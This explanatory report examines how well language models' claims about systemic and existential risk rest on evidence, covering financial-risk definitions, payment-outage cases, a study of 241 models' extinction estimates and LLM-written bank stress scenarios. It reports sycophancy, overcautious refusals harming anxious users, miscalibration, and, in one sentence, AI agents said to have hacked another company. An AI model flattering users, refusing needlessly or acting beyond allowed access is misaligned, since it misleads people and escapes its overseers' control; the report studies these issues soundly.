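# How well language models' claims about systemic risk are supported by evidence

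## What a claim of systemic risk needs as evidence

Systemic risk is the risk that a failure spreads through a connected system and damages the whole. Financial regulators use the term for banking crises, and European Union law also uses it for the most capable AI models. The term also appears in replies from chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to write answers in ordinary language). People give these chatbots a narrative (a news report, a scenario, a set of company documents, a personal experience) and ask what danger it reveals. The reply may be a risk claim, a statement that some harm is possible, likely or under way, with a stated or implied scale and probability.

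In an invented example, a user tells a chatbot that a regional payment firm had a two-day outage. Shops in her town could not take cards and her wages arrived late, but everything worked again on the third day. She asks what this means, and the chatbot replies that the outage reveals a systemic threat to the banking system.

That reply makes four claims. The first is that something happened (the triggering event). The second is that the trouble can spread from the payment firm to banks, and from those banks to others (the mechanism of spread). The third is that this spread would hurt the banking system and not just some of its customers (the scale of harm). The fourth is that all this is likely enough to be called a "threat" (the probability). The user's account is decent evidence for the first claim but not for the other three. The user didn't mention how many banks used the firm, whether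 they had another way to pay, or how often outages like this one end badly.

### What counts as systemic

After the financial crisis that began in 2007, the G20 governments asked the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board how to tell which firms and markets matter to the whole financial system. The response, IMF, BIS and FSB's *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), defines systemic risk as the risk of a disruption to financial services that is caused by an impairment of all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the real economy (economic life outside finance). By this definition, a fall in share prices that makes millions of people poorer is not systemic if no financial service breaks down, and a breakdown is not systemic if it has no significant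 effect on the real economy. FCA's *systemic risk*, a glossary entry from the British Financial Conduct Authority, and the EU rules cited in Banque centrale du Luxembourg's *Main concepts* use much the same wording.

In the example, a financial service did stop, but the harm was some lost card sales and a late wage payment, which is far less than serious harm to an economy.

The three bodies declined to draw a sharp line between systemic and non-systemic. They expected assessments to be matters of degree, and their sample scorecard runs from A (highly significant) to E (negligible). They also expected assessments to change with economic conditions. Geography matters too, since a firm can be important to a local financial system but hardly at all to a national one. The chatbot's phrase "the banking system" doesn't specify which system it means, and a claim might be defensible about the region's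 banks but not about the country's.

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk differently. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online text of the Act's definitions, limits the term to risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. General-purpose models can do many different tasks and be built into many different products. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, lists examples such as easier development of chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over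 autonomous models, and disinformation at scale.

The financial definition identifies systemic risk by how a breakdown spreads, while the Act identifies it by its source. A payment outage could ruin half a region's banks and still fall outside the Act if the kind of model it covers played no part. Evidence that a danger is systemic in the financial sense therefore doesn't, by itself, show that it is systemic in the Act's sense. However, the Act's definition of risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity applies to every risk claim, and a claim that addresses only one of these is incomplete.

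Existential risk, in the usage that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made standard, means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 was systemic but nowhere near existential, because economies recovered. A disaster can also be existential without spreading through a network, as a large enough asteroid impact would be. A chatbot's claim that a bank failure threatens humanity's future therefore requires a separate argument that the harm would be permanent, which evidence about banking cannot provide.

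### Evidence for each part

The triggering event is usually easy to document. A notice from the payment firm or statements from its bank customers would establish what stopped and for how long. The cause also matters, because a botched software update and a criminal attack differ in how likely they are to recur and to hit other firms.

Evidence for the mechanism should show the connections through which institutions could be affected. *Systemic Risk and the Financial System*, a textbook chapter, describes two models, the "domino", in which one institution's failure causes the next to fail, and the "tsunami", in which a single shock hits many institutions at once. An outage at a shared supplier can hit many institutions at once and also cause failures that spread from one to the next. The IMF, BIS and FSB suggested looking at size, whether anyone else can provide the same service, and interconnectedness,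 meaning how far distress at one institution makes distress at others more likely.

Showing that many firms share a supplier is not enough to show systemic risk. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk (2026)*, a mathematical treatment of AI agents in finance, distinguishes systematic risk, which many parties share and so cannot remove by diversifying, from systemic risk, which threatens the system as a whole. Ten small banks that rely on one payment firm have a systematic exposure. Whether it is also systemic depends on what the rest of the system relies on those banks for.

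*The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2023) traces one real case of this kind in detail, using confidential records of individual payments. After a cyberattack, a technology company that served many US banks took its own systems offline to limit the damage, and its customers lost their usual route to Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments. On the first and worst day, those banks sent 33% fewer payments than unaffected banks, and 46% less by value. Banks that had never used the company then received less money than they expected, and the shortfall was large enough that some borrowed, including from the Federal Reserve, or drew down reserves. They might in turn have paid others late, but they sent payments after hours, and the disruption largely stopped there.

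This is very strong evidence for a mechanism, but a mechanism alone doesn't establish systemic risk. The attack disrupted 0.32% of all Fedwire payments on its first day. Kotidis and Schreft estimate that the figure would have been 0.7% if the affected banks had not switched to slower manual methods. Ten very large banks account for 60% of Fedwire payments, and they mostly connect to it directly. Contagion did affect individual banks, but the payment system as a whole kept working. A customer of one affected bank could therefore have given a true and alarming account of that day without showing that the whole system was failing.

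A claim about scale needs a denominator, and the choice of denominator can make the same disruption look large or small. In 2024, a suspected ransomware attack hit C-Edge Technologies, a supplier to small Indian banks. *Interruption in Retail Payments*, a notice from the National Payments Corporation of India, announced that the operator had temporarily cut C-Edge off from the retail payment systems "to prevent larger impact". Nearly 300 banks lost service. According to Reuters' *Small Indian banks back online after ransomware attack, payments authority says*, these were a fifth of the country's cooperative and regional rural banks, and they were back online a day later. But an official quoted in an earlier Reuters report, carried by NDTV, put the affected share of national payment volume at only about 0.5%. Customers lost service partly because of the effort to contain the attack, but they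 could not have distinguished this from a spreading crisis by the outage alone.

*LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline (2025)* found that a stress scenario written by a model can sound catastrophic even when its numbers are mild, so vivid wording is a poor guide to the scale of a risk.

Probability is the hardest part to establish, and the part a narrative helps with least. A single outage shows that outages happen, but estimating how often they turn into banking crises requires a count of comparable incidents and of how many ended that way. The World Economic Forum's *Global financial stability at risk due to cyber threats, IMF warns* (2024) quotes a 2024 IMF report, which said that cyber incidents "thus far have not been systemic" but warned that new technology and geopolitical tension were raising the risk. That record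 is strong evidence against treating a two-day regional outage as a systemic threat. It does not show that the probability is zero, because a rare disaster may not appear in a short record.

The record may also be going out of date. In the IMF staff note *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) argue that AI makes simultaneous attacks on widely shared software more likely and could turn incidents that once stayed isolated into systemic events. They cite the February 2025 outage of TARGET, the euro area's central payment and settlement services, as a disruption that spilled into core markets. That comparison gives the chatbot's claim very little support, because TARGET is at the centre of its network, unlike the firm in the example.

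Theory cannot supply the missing evidence either. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* bases its figures on parameters chosen for illustration and says they should be read as "existence proofs of structure, not as forecasts". A model of this kind can show that a chain of failures is possible, but not how likely it is. The paper leaves open how to estimate the model's key quantities from real data.

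### Grounded, true, warranted

The question "Is the chatbot right?" combines three questions that can have different answers. A claim is grounded if the material the user supplied or the model cited supports it. It is true if it describes the world accurately. It is warranted if all the relevant evidence, including evidence outside the narrative, justifies its scope and strength.

A claim can be grounded without being warranted or true. If the user had added that a friend at a bank told her the region's banks nearly collapsed, a reply that repeated this would then be grounded, because her message supports it. It would not be warranted, because second-hand talk is weak evidence for so large a claim, and the claim may well be false.

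In another version of the example, the message and reply are the same, but an inquiry a year later opens records nobody outside the firm had seen. Every bank in the country turns out to have depended on the firm, with no backup, and a third day offline would have stopped lending. The reply was true, but it was still a guess when the chatbot made it.

A calmer reply can be warranted without being grounded. Suppose the chatbot had said, without citing anything, that an outage like this very probably did not endanger the banking system. Her message doesn't support that claim, but the American and Indian cases and the IMF's record do. A warranted claim can also be false. For example, a chatbot might conclude that the danger is slight because an official register wrongly shows that the firm serves only three small banks.

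Whether a risk claim turns out to be true is often the least useful test of it. If a model puts the chance of a crisis at 5% and no crisis comes, the estimate may still have been right. Readers can check at the time whether the evidence justified 5% rather than 0.1%. Comparing a reply only with the user's own text will miss this, because a reply that accurately repeats an exaggerated story will pass.

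### How the answers go wrong

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user at the cost of accuracy. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language (2026)* defines it similarly and traces it to training that rewards the answers human raters prefer. *WildSEEK (2026)*, an evaluation of how models answer people who seek information, includes under the term giving hollow flattery, accepting doubtful premises uncritically, mirroring preferences, omitting caveats and validating contested positions to save the user's face. If the user in the example had written "this shows the banks are next, doesn't it?", a yes might have been sycophancy. But she asked an open question, so the chatbot's alarm needs some other explanation.

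Overgeneralisation, or drawing a conclusion broader than the evidence supports, is one possible cause of unsupported claims of systemic risk. For instance, a model might turn "This firm failed for two days" into "payment firms are a weak point in the banking system". The second sentence is a generic. It gives no number or frequency, so it is hard to refute and easy to read as applying to all or most payment firms. Work on summaries of scientific papers distinguishes several ways in which models broaden conclusions, none of which requires the user to have an opinion.

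Calibration concerns only the probability in a claim, and measures how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster says "10%" on a hundred occasions, the event happens about ten times. A single answer therefore can't show whether a model is well calibrated. Calibration is even harder to assess when a claim uses words like "threat" and "likely", which don't correspond to fixed probabilities. *Consistent but Miscalibrated (2026)* tested how models explain likelihood and uncertainty in ordinary language and found them generally consistent but miscalibrated, particularly on uncertainty. So the fact that a chatbot gives the same warning every time is no reason to believe the warning.

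All of these errors can lead a model to exaggerate a weak risk, as in the example, or to dismiss a real one. If the firm had settled payments for every bank in the country, "just a glitch" would have been the wrong answer. A sycophantic model might tell a frightened user that the risk is systemic and tell a user who wants reassurance that the same event is just a glitch.

Research on health advice illustrates both errors, though the quality of the evidence is uneven. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment (2025)*, a position paper, argues that overcautious replies harm people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder, who often turn to chatbots for reassurance. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice? (2026)* provides evidence of the opposite error. It examined 400 real conversations, 100 from each of four countries. A judge model (a language model that scores another model's answers) rated 128 of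 them high-risk, and 61 of those contained incorrect or harmful advice. The 61 can't be read as a count of dismissed dangers, because the category includes factual mistakes as well as missing safety warnings, and only one researcher did the coding. The result is still enough to rule out training models to sound less worried as an easy remedy.

No established benchmark appears to test the whole problem by giving models narratives and checking the event, mechanism, scale and probability in their claims. The closest is probably the Systemic Risk Index in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence (2026)*, which links ratings of AI models under the EU's rules to the test results behind them, but it covers the risks that models pose rather than their claims about risk. The available evidence comes from studies of separate parts of the problem: the probabilities models state, how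 broad their conclusions are, how readily they agree with a user, and how they respond to apparent wrongdoing.

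## 241 models asked for the probability of human extinction from AI

A chatbot that calls something a "threat" leaves open how likely the harm is, but researchers can ask it for a number. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The median answer was 10.0%, and the models differed from one another far less than human experts do. Their agreement is weak evidence about the risk itself, because the models learned from much of the same text.

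### How Kauk asked

Julian Kauk, a researcher at Friedrich Schiller University Jena in Germany, took the question word for word from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024). The question is how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It has no time limit, and it combines two outcomes, since people could lose control of their future without dying out.

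Each model had to return a best estimate between 0 and 1, the bounds of a 90% interval around it, one primary cause and an explanation of at most 150 words. The prompt listed four causes: loss of control over AI (labelled "rogue AI"), competitive pressure to deploy unsafe AI, accidents and failures inside organisations, and malicious use. Their order varied randomly between calls. Because the prompt specified the scale of the harm and the possible causes, the models mainly had to supply the probability.

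The models came from 33 developers, and Kauk reached them all through OpenRouter, a platform that offers many companies' models. Kauk left out specialised models, such as those for coding or role play, and queried the rest at every available reasoning setting, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Kauk ran each query five times on 6 November 2026, without web access. The 3,330 calls cost about $35, and 96.7% produced a valid answer.

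### What the models answered

At their default settings, the middle 90% of models gave probabilities from 3.5% to 15.8%. In the 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered this question with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and their middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. A minority of researchers gave very high answers, which raised their mean far above their median. The models have no such minority, and their mean of 10.2% is almost the same as their median.

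More expensive models gave higher estimates. Kauk used price as a rough stand-in for capability and found that a tenfold higher price went with estimated odds 1.29 times as high, which would raise a 10% estimate to about 12.5%. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% at the low end of the price range to 13.2% at the high end. Models from Chinese developers also gave somewhat higher estimates than American ones, but a joint test of all regional differences was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

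Newer models' estimates were not clearly higher or lower than those of older models, but they varied less. The standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points for models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 for those released on or after that date. However, the newer models' intervals had higher upper bounds, expressing more uncertainty.

More reasoning had a similar effect. It barely changed the best estimate but raised the upper bound. Compared with the medium setting, the upper bound was 2.7 points higher at the maximum setting and 1.5 points lower with no reasoning.

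The models' answers about the cause hardly differed. Loss of control accounted for 88% of answers at default settings and competitive pressure for 10%. Almost no model chose malicious use.

### What people have answered

AI Impacts, the group behind the 2023 survey, asked researchers the same question again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, the median had risen from 5% to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. The models' median was also 10%.

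The match is less impressive than it looks. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small change of opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%, and the mean rose by only about two points. Only about 10% of the invited researchers replied, and the survey team thinks it reached too few people at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. The researchers who replied also disagreed widely, which the median doesn't show. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that a quarter gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, and concludes that the field has no consensus for outsiders to trust.

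Forecasting tournaments have produced lower figures. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament, held from June to October 2022, of experts on existential risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute asked its regular panel of AI experts in May and June 2026 about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The experts answered once for a world where AI progresses slowly and remains an assistant, and once for a world where AI can match or beat the best humans by 2030.

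| Who answered | Outcome and deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 241 language models, November 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 10.0% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 10% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI, by 2100 | 3% |
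| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI, by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI expert panel, 2026, slow progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% |
| AI expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2100 | 10% |

Only the first three rows answer the same question. Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament* explains that the tournament counted a fall in world population below 5,000 as extinction, which even a nuclear war would be very unlikely to cause. Billions of people living under the permanent control of machines would count in Kauk's question but not in the tournament's. The expert panel's catastrophe is far milder than extinction, so its 10% estimate under rapid progress doesn't support a 10% chance of extinction. It isn't a strict upper limit on Kauk's figure either, because disempowerment could happen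 without killing anyone.

Differences in definition don't explain all the disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI forecast the same event, an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The concerned group put the probability at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12%. Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who had chosen to attend a talk about AI risk at Harvard answered nearly the same question as Kauk's, and their median answer was in the 40% to 60% range.

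### Agreement without independence

Suppose 241 newspapers print the same casualty figure after an earthquake. The figure is probably close to right if each paper sent its own reporter. But if they all copied it from one news agency, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the agency's report.

If the errors of any two estimators have a correlation of ρ, averaging n estimates is only as accurate as averaging n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. For 241 models, that is about two independent estimates if the correlation is 0.5, and still fewer than ten if it is 0.1. Nobody can measure the correlation for extinction risk, because that would require knowing the true risk. But there is good reason to think it is high. Developers train their models on overlapping text and then adjust them with similar methods. In other fields, models' risk estimates also resemble one another more than experts'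 estimates do.

If the true risk were 1%, the models would probably still have answered about 10%. The books, papers and interviews they learned from would be much the same, since their authors don't know the true risk. If so, the models' answers can't help anyone tell a 1% risk from a 10% risk.

Figures near 10% were easy to find in print long before Kauk's test. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimate of a one in six chance of human extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about ten percentage points. It also reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus put extinction from all causes by 2100 at 5%, with about three points from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who gave a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically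 wrong for civilisation. Survey reports also use 10% as a threshold. Grace and colleagues found that 41.2% to 51.4% of researchers, depending on the wording, gave a chance above 10%, so readers saw that figure even where the median was 5%.

The most recent publicity came too late to explain much about the models' answers. In September 2026, the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reported that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Developers had trained most of the models in Kauk's test before that article and the survey published the same month, so if the models reflect human estimates, they mostly reflect older ones.

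Experts have no past AI catastrophes on which to base their estimates, and they have also read one another's estimates. This limits how much can be learned from models that repeat expert opinion. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, called a 10% chance within a decade not unreasonable. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it". The number of models asked does not by itself make their answers better founded than his.

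### What the explanations show

Kauk searched the explanations by computer for words that might indicate borrowing, such as "survey", "poll", "researcher", "expert" and "forecaster". At least one appeared in 18% of the valid answers. Kauk takes this as a sign that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments.

The count could overstate or understate how many answers were influenced by surveys. An explanation that mentions researchers working on safety would count even if no survey influenced the number. An explanation that discusses only misaligned goals would not count, even if the model had learned "10%" from a survey report. Explanations also may not describe how a model arrived at its number, because a model can produce a plausible justification for a figure that came from somewhere else. The 18% therefore shows that references to human opinion are fairly common, but not that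 18% of the models copied a survey or that the other 82% of answers were independent.

### Could the models know something about themselves?

Kauk also raises the possibility that strong models' estimates rest partly on what the models know about their own abilities, and not only on what people have written. Earlier experiments found that models can to some degree predict which questions they will answer correctly and describe habits they acquired in training. If this self-knowledge grows with capability, it might influence the estimates of strong models. Three of the results would fit this explanation. The more expensive models gave higher estimates, and the newer models agreed more closely and gave higher upper bounds.

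Each of these patterns has a more ordinary explanation. Newer models may agree because they share more training text or because developers now use similar methods to shape the models' answers. Expensive models may have learned more from writing about AI risk, much of which expresses alarm. Price is also an imperfect measure of capability.

The release dates count somewhat against the self-knowledge explanation. Newer models are generally much more capable than older ones at the same price, so they should have given higher estimates if capability raised them. Kauk's best estimate is that the odds rise by 6% with each later year of release, which would move a model from 10% to 10.5%. The margin of error runs from a slight fall to a rise of about two percentage points, so a modest effect remains possible.

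A model could accurately report that it can find flaws in software without being able to estimate the probability of human extinction. That probability also depends on systems that don't exist yet and on what companies and governments do about them, and information about a model's own abilities doesn't help predict either. Kauk suggests two tests that would better separate the explanations. The first checks whether the estimates follow measured capabilities, and the second withholds published estimates from a model's training to see whether it still produces a similar figure.

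### Repeatable answers

Kauk asked every question five times because a model's answer varies from run to run. The intraclass correlation measures the share of variation in answers that comes from lasting differences between models (strictly, between combinations of a model and a reasoning setting) rather than chance differences between runs. For a single run it was 0.54, so chance accounted for nearly half of the variation. If one model answers 8% and another answers 12% in single runs, the difference may be due to chance alone. Averaging five runs cancels much of this noise and raises the correlation to 0.85, which is high enough to compare models with some confidence.

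The averaging also slightly exaggerates how much more the models agree with one another than the researchers do, because each researcher answered only once. Based on the two correlations, single answers from the models would have a standard deviation of roughly 6 points, rather than the 4.6 that Kauk reports for the averages. The researchers' standard deviation was 23.0, so their answers would still vary much more than the models'.

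Neither correlation shows whether 10% is the right answer. If every estimate had been a tenth as large, the median would have been 1% and both correlations would have been the same. All five runs agreed on the cause in 72% of cases, but this doesn't show that the cause is correct either. A model can reliably repeat a claim it learned from its training text whether or not anyone had good evidence for it.

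### One wording and no story

All of these results come from one English prompt. Surveys of people show that wording can matter a lot, though not always. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the 2023 survey on this point by noting that three of four differently worded questions about extinction or similar outcomes produced a median of 5%, and the fourth produced 10%. Those answers are stable by the standards of such surveys, but they still differ by a factor of two, as much as the models differ from the 2023 researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, finds substantial framing effects in expert surveys on AI. In the December 2024 survey, for example, researchers expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but expected every occupation to be automatable only by 2098.

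Asking about extinction may itself influence the answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey because he thinks such questions promote the idea that AI is an existential threat. Portfolio mentions another survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns, and only 3% named existential risk as their main one. This shows how much asking about a risk can draw attention to it, but it doesn't contradict the 10% median, since a person can think a disaster has a 10% chance and still worry more about something else. The newest poll didn't ask for probabilities. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that Cybernews asked 103 researchers in October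 2026 whether self-improving AI could plausibly pose a major risk to humanity within five years. About 30% found it very plausible and 33% somewhat plausible, which can't be converted into a percentage risk.

No published study appears to have put the extinction question to models in several wordings. The closest comparison is informal. Sofokleous10's *How could Artificial Intelligence wipe out humanity?* (2026) carries a Business Insider article for which reporters asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok to rank the extinction scenarios that experts discuss. All four answers mentioned that many experts consider human misuse of AI the more immediate threat, whereas almost none of the models in Kauk's preprint chose malicious use. The two questions differ, because a more immediate threat need not be the more likely cause of extinction, and Gemini still ranked loss of control as the most likely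 scenario. Even so, the article and the preprint give different impressions of which risks models emphasize.

Kauk counted replies without numbers as invalid, so the answer that nobody knows was not allowed. A reply could express doubt only through a wider interval, and nobody can score that interval against an event that has not happened. Kauk also ran a pilot with an earlier version of the prompt but did not analyse the results.

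Finally, the prompt did not describe any incident. People who ask a chatbot about danger usually have something in front of them, such as a report of the 700 AI agents at OpenAI that hacked into another company in the summer of 2026. Adding such a report to the prompt might raise a model's estimate, for example from 10% to 30%, or have no effect. Kauk's data include only estimates made without a report, so measuring the effect would require an experiment that adds one.

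## Bank stress scenarios written from news headlines

Banks and their regulators use stress scenarios to estimate how much a bank or an investment portfolio would lose in a bad but plausible future. Each scenario combines a short story, such as a run on lenders, with figures for growth, inflation and interest rates, which analysts use to calculate the losses. In one study, language models wrote such scenarios with and without news headlines in the prompt, a comparison close to the experiment that was not possible with Kauk's data. The severity of the scenarios depended largely on the instructions and barely changed when headlines were included.

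The Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank (ECB) set stress scenarios for the banks they supervise, and banks also write their own. Writing scenarios takes experts a lot of time, and statistical models work poorly for events missing from their data, such as pandemics. A language model can quickly write hundreds of scenarios for a bank's risk committee to choose from and edit.

### From headlines to losses

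Masoud Soleimani of the University of Pisa posted *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* in December 2025 and later revised it with new runs from August 2026. The revised version tests OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna and the older, openly available Llama-3.1-8B on the G7 countries.

For each country, Soleimani compiled a profile from the International Monetary Fund's growth and inflation projections for 2027 and the current central bank interest rate. Half of the prompts also included up to 20 headlines, which a program picked to cover different topics. Half used retrieval, in which a program searched the profiles and added the three most relevant to the prompt. For the United States, these tended to include the profiles of Canada and the United Kingdom.

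Soleimani wrote 30 prompt templates, each with its own story, such as a cyberattack or a fall in commodity prices. Each template was meant to produce a "contained", "severe" or "systemic" scenario and gave a range for how far growth should fall below the projection. The model had to return figures for growth, inflation and the interest rate in late 2027, an explanation, the sectors at risk and a severity label. Each run combined the 30 templates with seven countries and four combinations of headlines and retrieval, producing 840 scenarios. After a filter removed scenarios with absurd or contradictory figures, 838 of GPT's and 744 of Llama's remained.

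To calculate losses, a program subtracts the projected growth rate from the scenario's growth rate. It assumes that US stocks fall 3.5% for each percentage point of lost growth, and it converts changes in inflation and interest rates in a similar way. It then simulates 20,000 versions of one quarter for a portfolio of 60% US stocks, 30% US government bonds and 10% gold. The size of the price swings, and how closely the assets move together, depends on a severity index λ between 0 and 1:

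covariance = (1 − λ) × calm-market covariance + λ × crisis covariance

Half of λ comes from the scenario's figures and half from a score for how severe its explanation sounds. The main result is value-at-risk, here the loss that only 5% of simulated quarters exceed. It is 4.9% of the portfolio based on past market returns. Under GPT's scenarios, it averaged 3.94 times that, or about 19%.

The multiple is useful for comparing scenarios but doesn't measure what a real portfolio would lose. Soleimani chose the 3.5% by hand, and an attempt to estimate it from 43 quarters of US data gave a range that included zero. The multiple also depends on the benchmark. The same losses are only 2.43 times as large when compared with another standard estimate of normal risk.

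### Severity came from the prompt

GPT's scenarios had an average growth shortfall of 2.0 percentage points in the contained tier, 4.0 in the severe tier and 6.3 in the systemic tier. Each average was within 0.2 points of the middle of the range in the prompt, although the prompt included an instruction not to default to the middle. In an analysis of variance, the choice of template accounted for 87% of the variation in GPT's loss multiples that the other factors left unexplained, compared with 40% for Llama. GPT's ten most extreme scenarios all came from one template, about a currency and funding crisis in emerging markets.

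Soleimani acknowledges that the 87% is largely built into the design, since the prompts gave a range for how severe each scenario should be. In a further run without these ranges, GPT's average shortfall fell from 3.85 to 2.20 points, the scenarios varied less than half as much, and the loss multiples fell by 17%. The very severe scenarios had therefore come from the ranges rather than GPT's assessment of the economy.

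GPT labelled 95% of these milder scenarios "severe". When the prompts included ranges, the scenarios it labelled "severe" had an average shortfall of 4.0 points, and a shortfall of 2.2 points would have been close to the average for "contained". GPT therefore used the same label for recessions of very different depths, depending on whether the prompt included ranges.

With the ranges in place, headlines made no detectable difference to GPT's loss multiples. Without the ranges, headlines had a statistically significant effect but explained only about 1% of the remaining variation. These results don't show whether a report of one alarming event would change a model's answer, because twenty headlines about a country's economy are a much weaker prompt than a story about a disaster.

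The models also showed little sign of assessing each country separately. GPT gave the United States the largest average shortfall and Italy the smallest, but their recessions were similar, with output shrinking by 2.0% in the United States and 3.0% in Italy. The American shortfall was larger mainly because projected American growth was higher.

### Alarming prose, mild numbers

Soleimani scored each explanation with a separate language program that had no access to the scenario's other fields. The program estimates the probabilities that a text describes normal conditions, stress or a crisis, and combines them into a severity score from 0 to 1. If the prose matched the figures, severity scores and growth would have a strong negative correlation. The correlation was −0.12 in GPT's main run, −0.11 in an identical repeat and −0.06 for Llama. At −0.12, the severity of the prose accounts for about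 1% of the variation in growth. From the least to the most alarming explanation, the growth figure changed by only about 0.8 percentage points.

GPT's growth figures within each tier were so similar that even a strong link would be hard to detect. After a statistical correction for this, the link was strong in the contained tier (−0.85, and −0.65 in the repeat). It remained weak in the severe and systemic tiers, which made up 73% of the scenarios, and in the severe tier it was in the wrong direction. Llama's figures varied enough to need little correction, and they showed almost no link in any tier.

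The scoring program is the weakest part of this evidence. Nobody has checked its scores against experts' judgements of financial severity, and it never classified an explanation as describing normal conditions. Random errors in the scores would make the correlation look weaker than it is, so expert ratings of the same explanations might show a stronger one.

In one of GPT's scenarios for Canada, a sudden fall in the prices of US corporate debt and technology shares causes losses at banks and investment funds, and Canadian house prices, exports and spending decline. The Bank of Canada responds by supplying cash to the markets and cutting interest rates. Growth is −3.8%, which is 5.7 points below the projected +1.9%. This shortfall is almost twice the 3-point shock that the paper's first version used to represent 2008–09. GPT labelled the scenario "systemic", but the program scored the explanation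 at only 0.68, closer to "stress" than to "crisis".

The two invented scenarios in the table use the same projection and the study's assumption about stocks.

| Scenario | Explanation | Growth | Shortfall | Assumed fall in stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT's scenario | Banks and funds take losses, and the central bank steps in | −3.8% | 5.7 points | 20% |
| Invented, alarming prose | Panic sweeps world markets and the banks are on the brink | +0.4% | 1.5 points | 5% |
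| Invented, calm prose | House prices soften, and households and banks become more cautious | −5.0% | 6.9 points | 24% |

A committee that read only the explanations would worry most about the panic scenario, although stocks fall only about a fifth as much in it as in the calm scenario. It would spend its time on the wrong scenario while the figures went into the bank's capital planning. Repeating the growth rate in the explanation, as GPT did for Canada, helps only if readers compare it with the projection.

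The wording can also distort the calculation. In the Canadian scenario, the severity index λ is 0.54, the average of 0.41 from the figures and 0.68 from the prose. More frightening prose would raise λ and make the simulated markets more volatile, even if the growth figure stayed the same.

Reading the prose doesn't reveal arithmetic mistakes. Llama had to report the new level of each figure and its change from the starting point. In 89.5% of its accepted scenarios, at least one stated change was off by more than half a percentage point. GPT's levels and changes agreed every time. Soleimani found Llama's errors with an automatic check that subtracts the starting level from the new one.

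### Similar prompts, similar scenarios

Soleimani warns that if many institutions use similar prompts, their scenarios may be more alike than their varied stories suggest. If every bank prepared for roughly the same recession, all of them could be unprepared for a different one. This warning is an inference from the finding that severity comes from the prompt. The study didn't involve any banks or compare prompts written by different institutions.

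The results do make the warning plausible. Given the same templates, GPT and Llama produced almost identical average shortfalls, 3.85 and 3.84 points, and their most common severity label matched on 29 of the 30 templates. However, Llama's growth figures varied four to seven times as much as GPT's within each tier, so using different models would restore some variety. How much banks' scenarios would converge depends on how similar their prompts are, which is unknown.

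### Checking models' readings against events

Soleimani's scenarios are hypothetical, so later events can't show whether they were right. Ratings of real news are easier to check. *A SPOT in the dark*, an ECB working paper by Kellner, Lang and colleagues, used GPT-4o-mini to assess about 1.065 million Financial Times articles published between January 2005 and May 2026.

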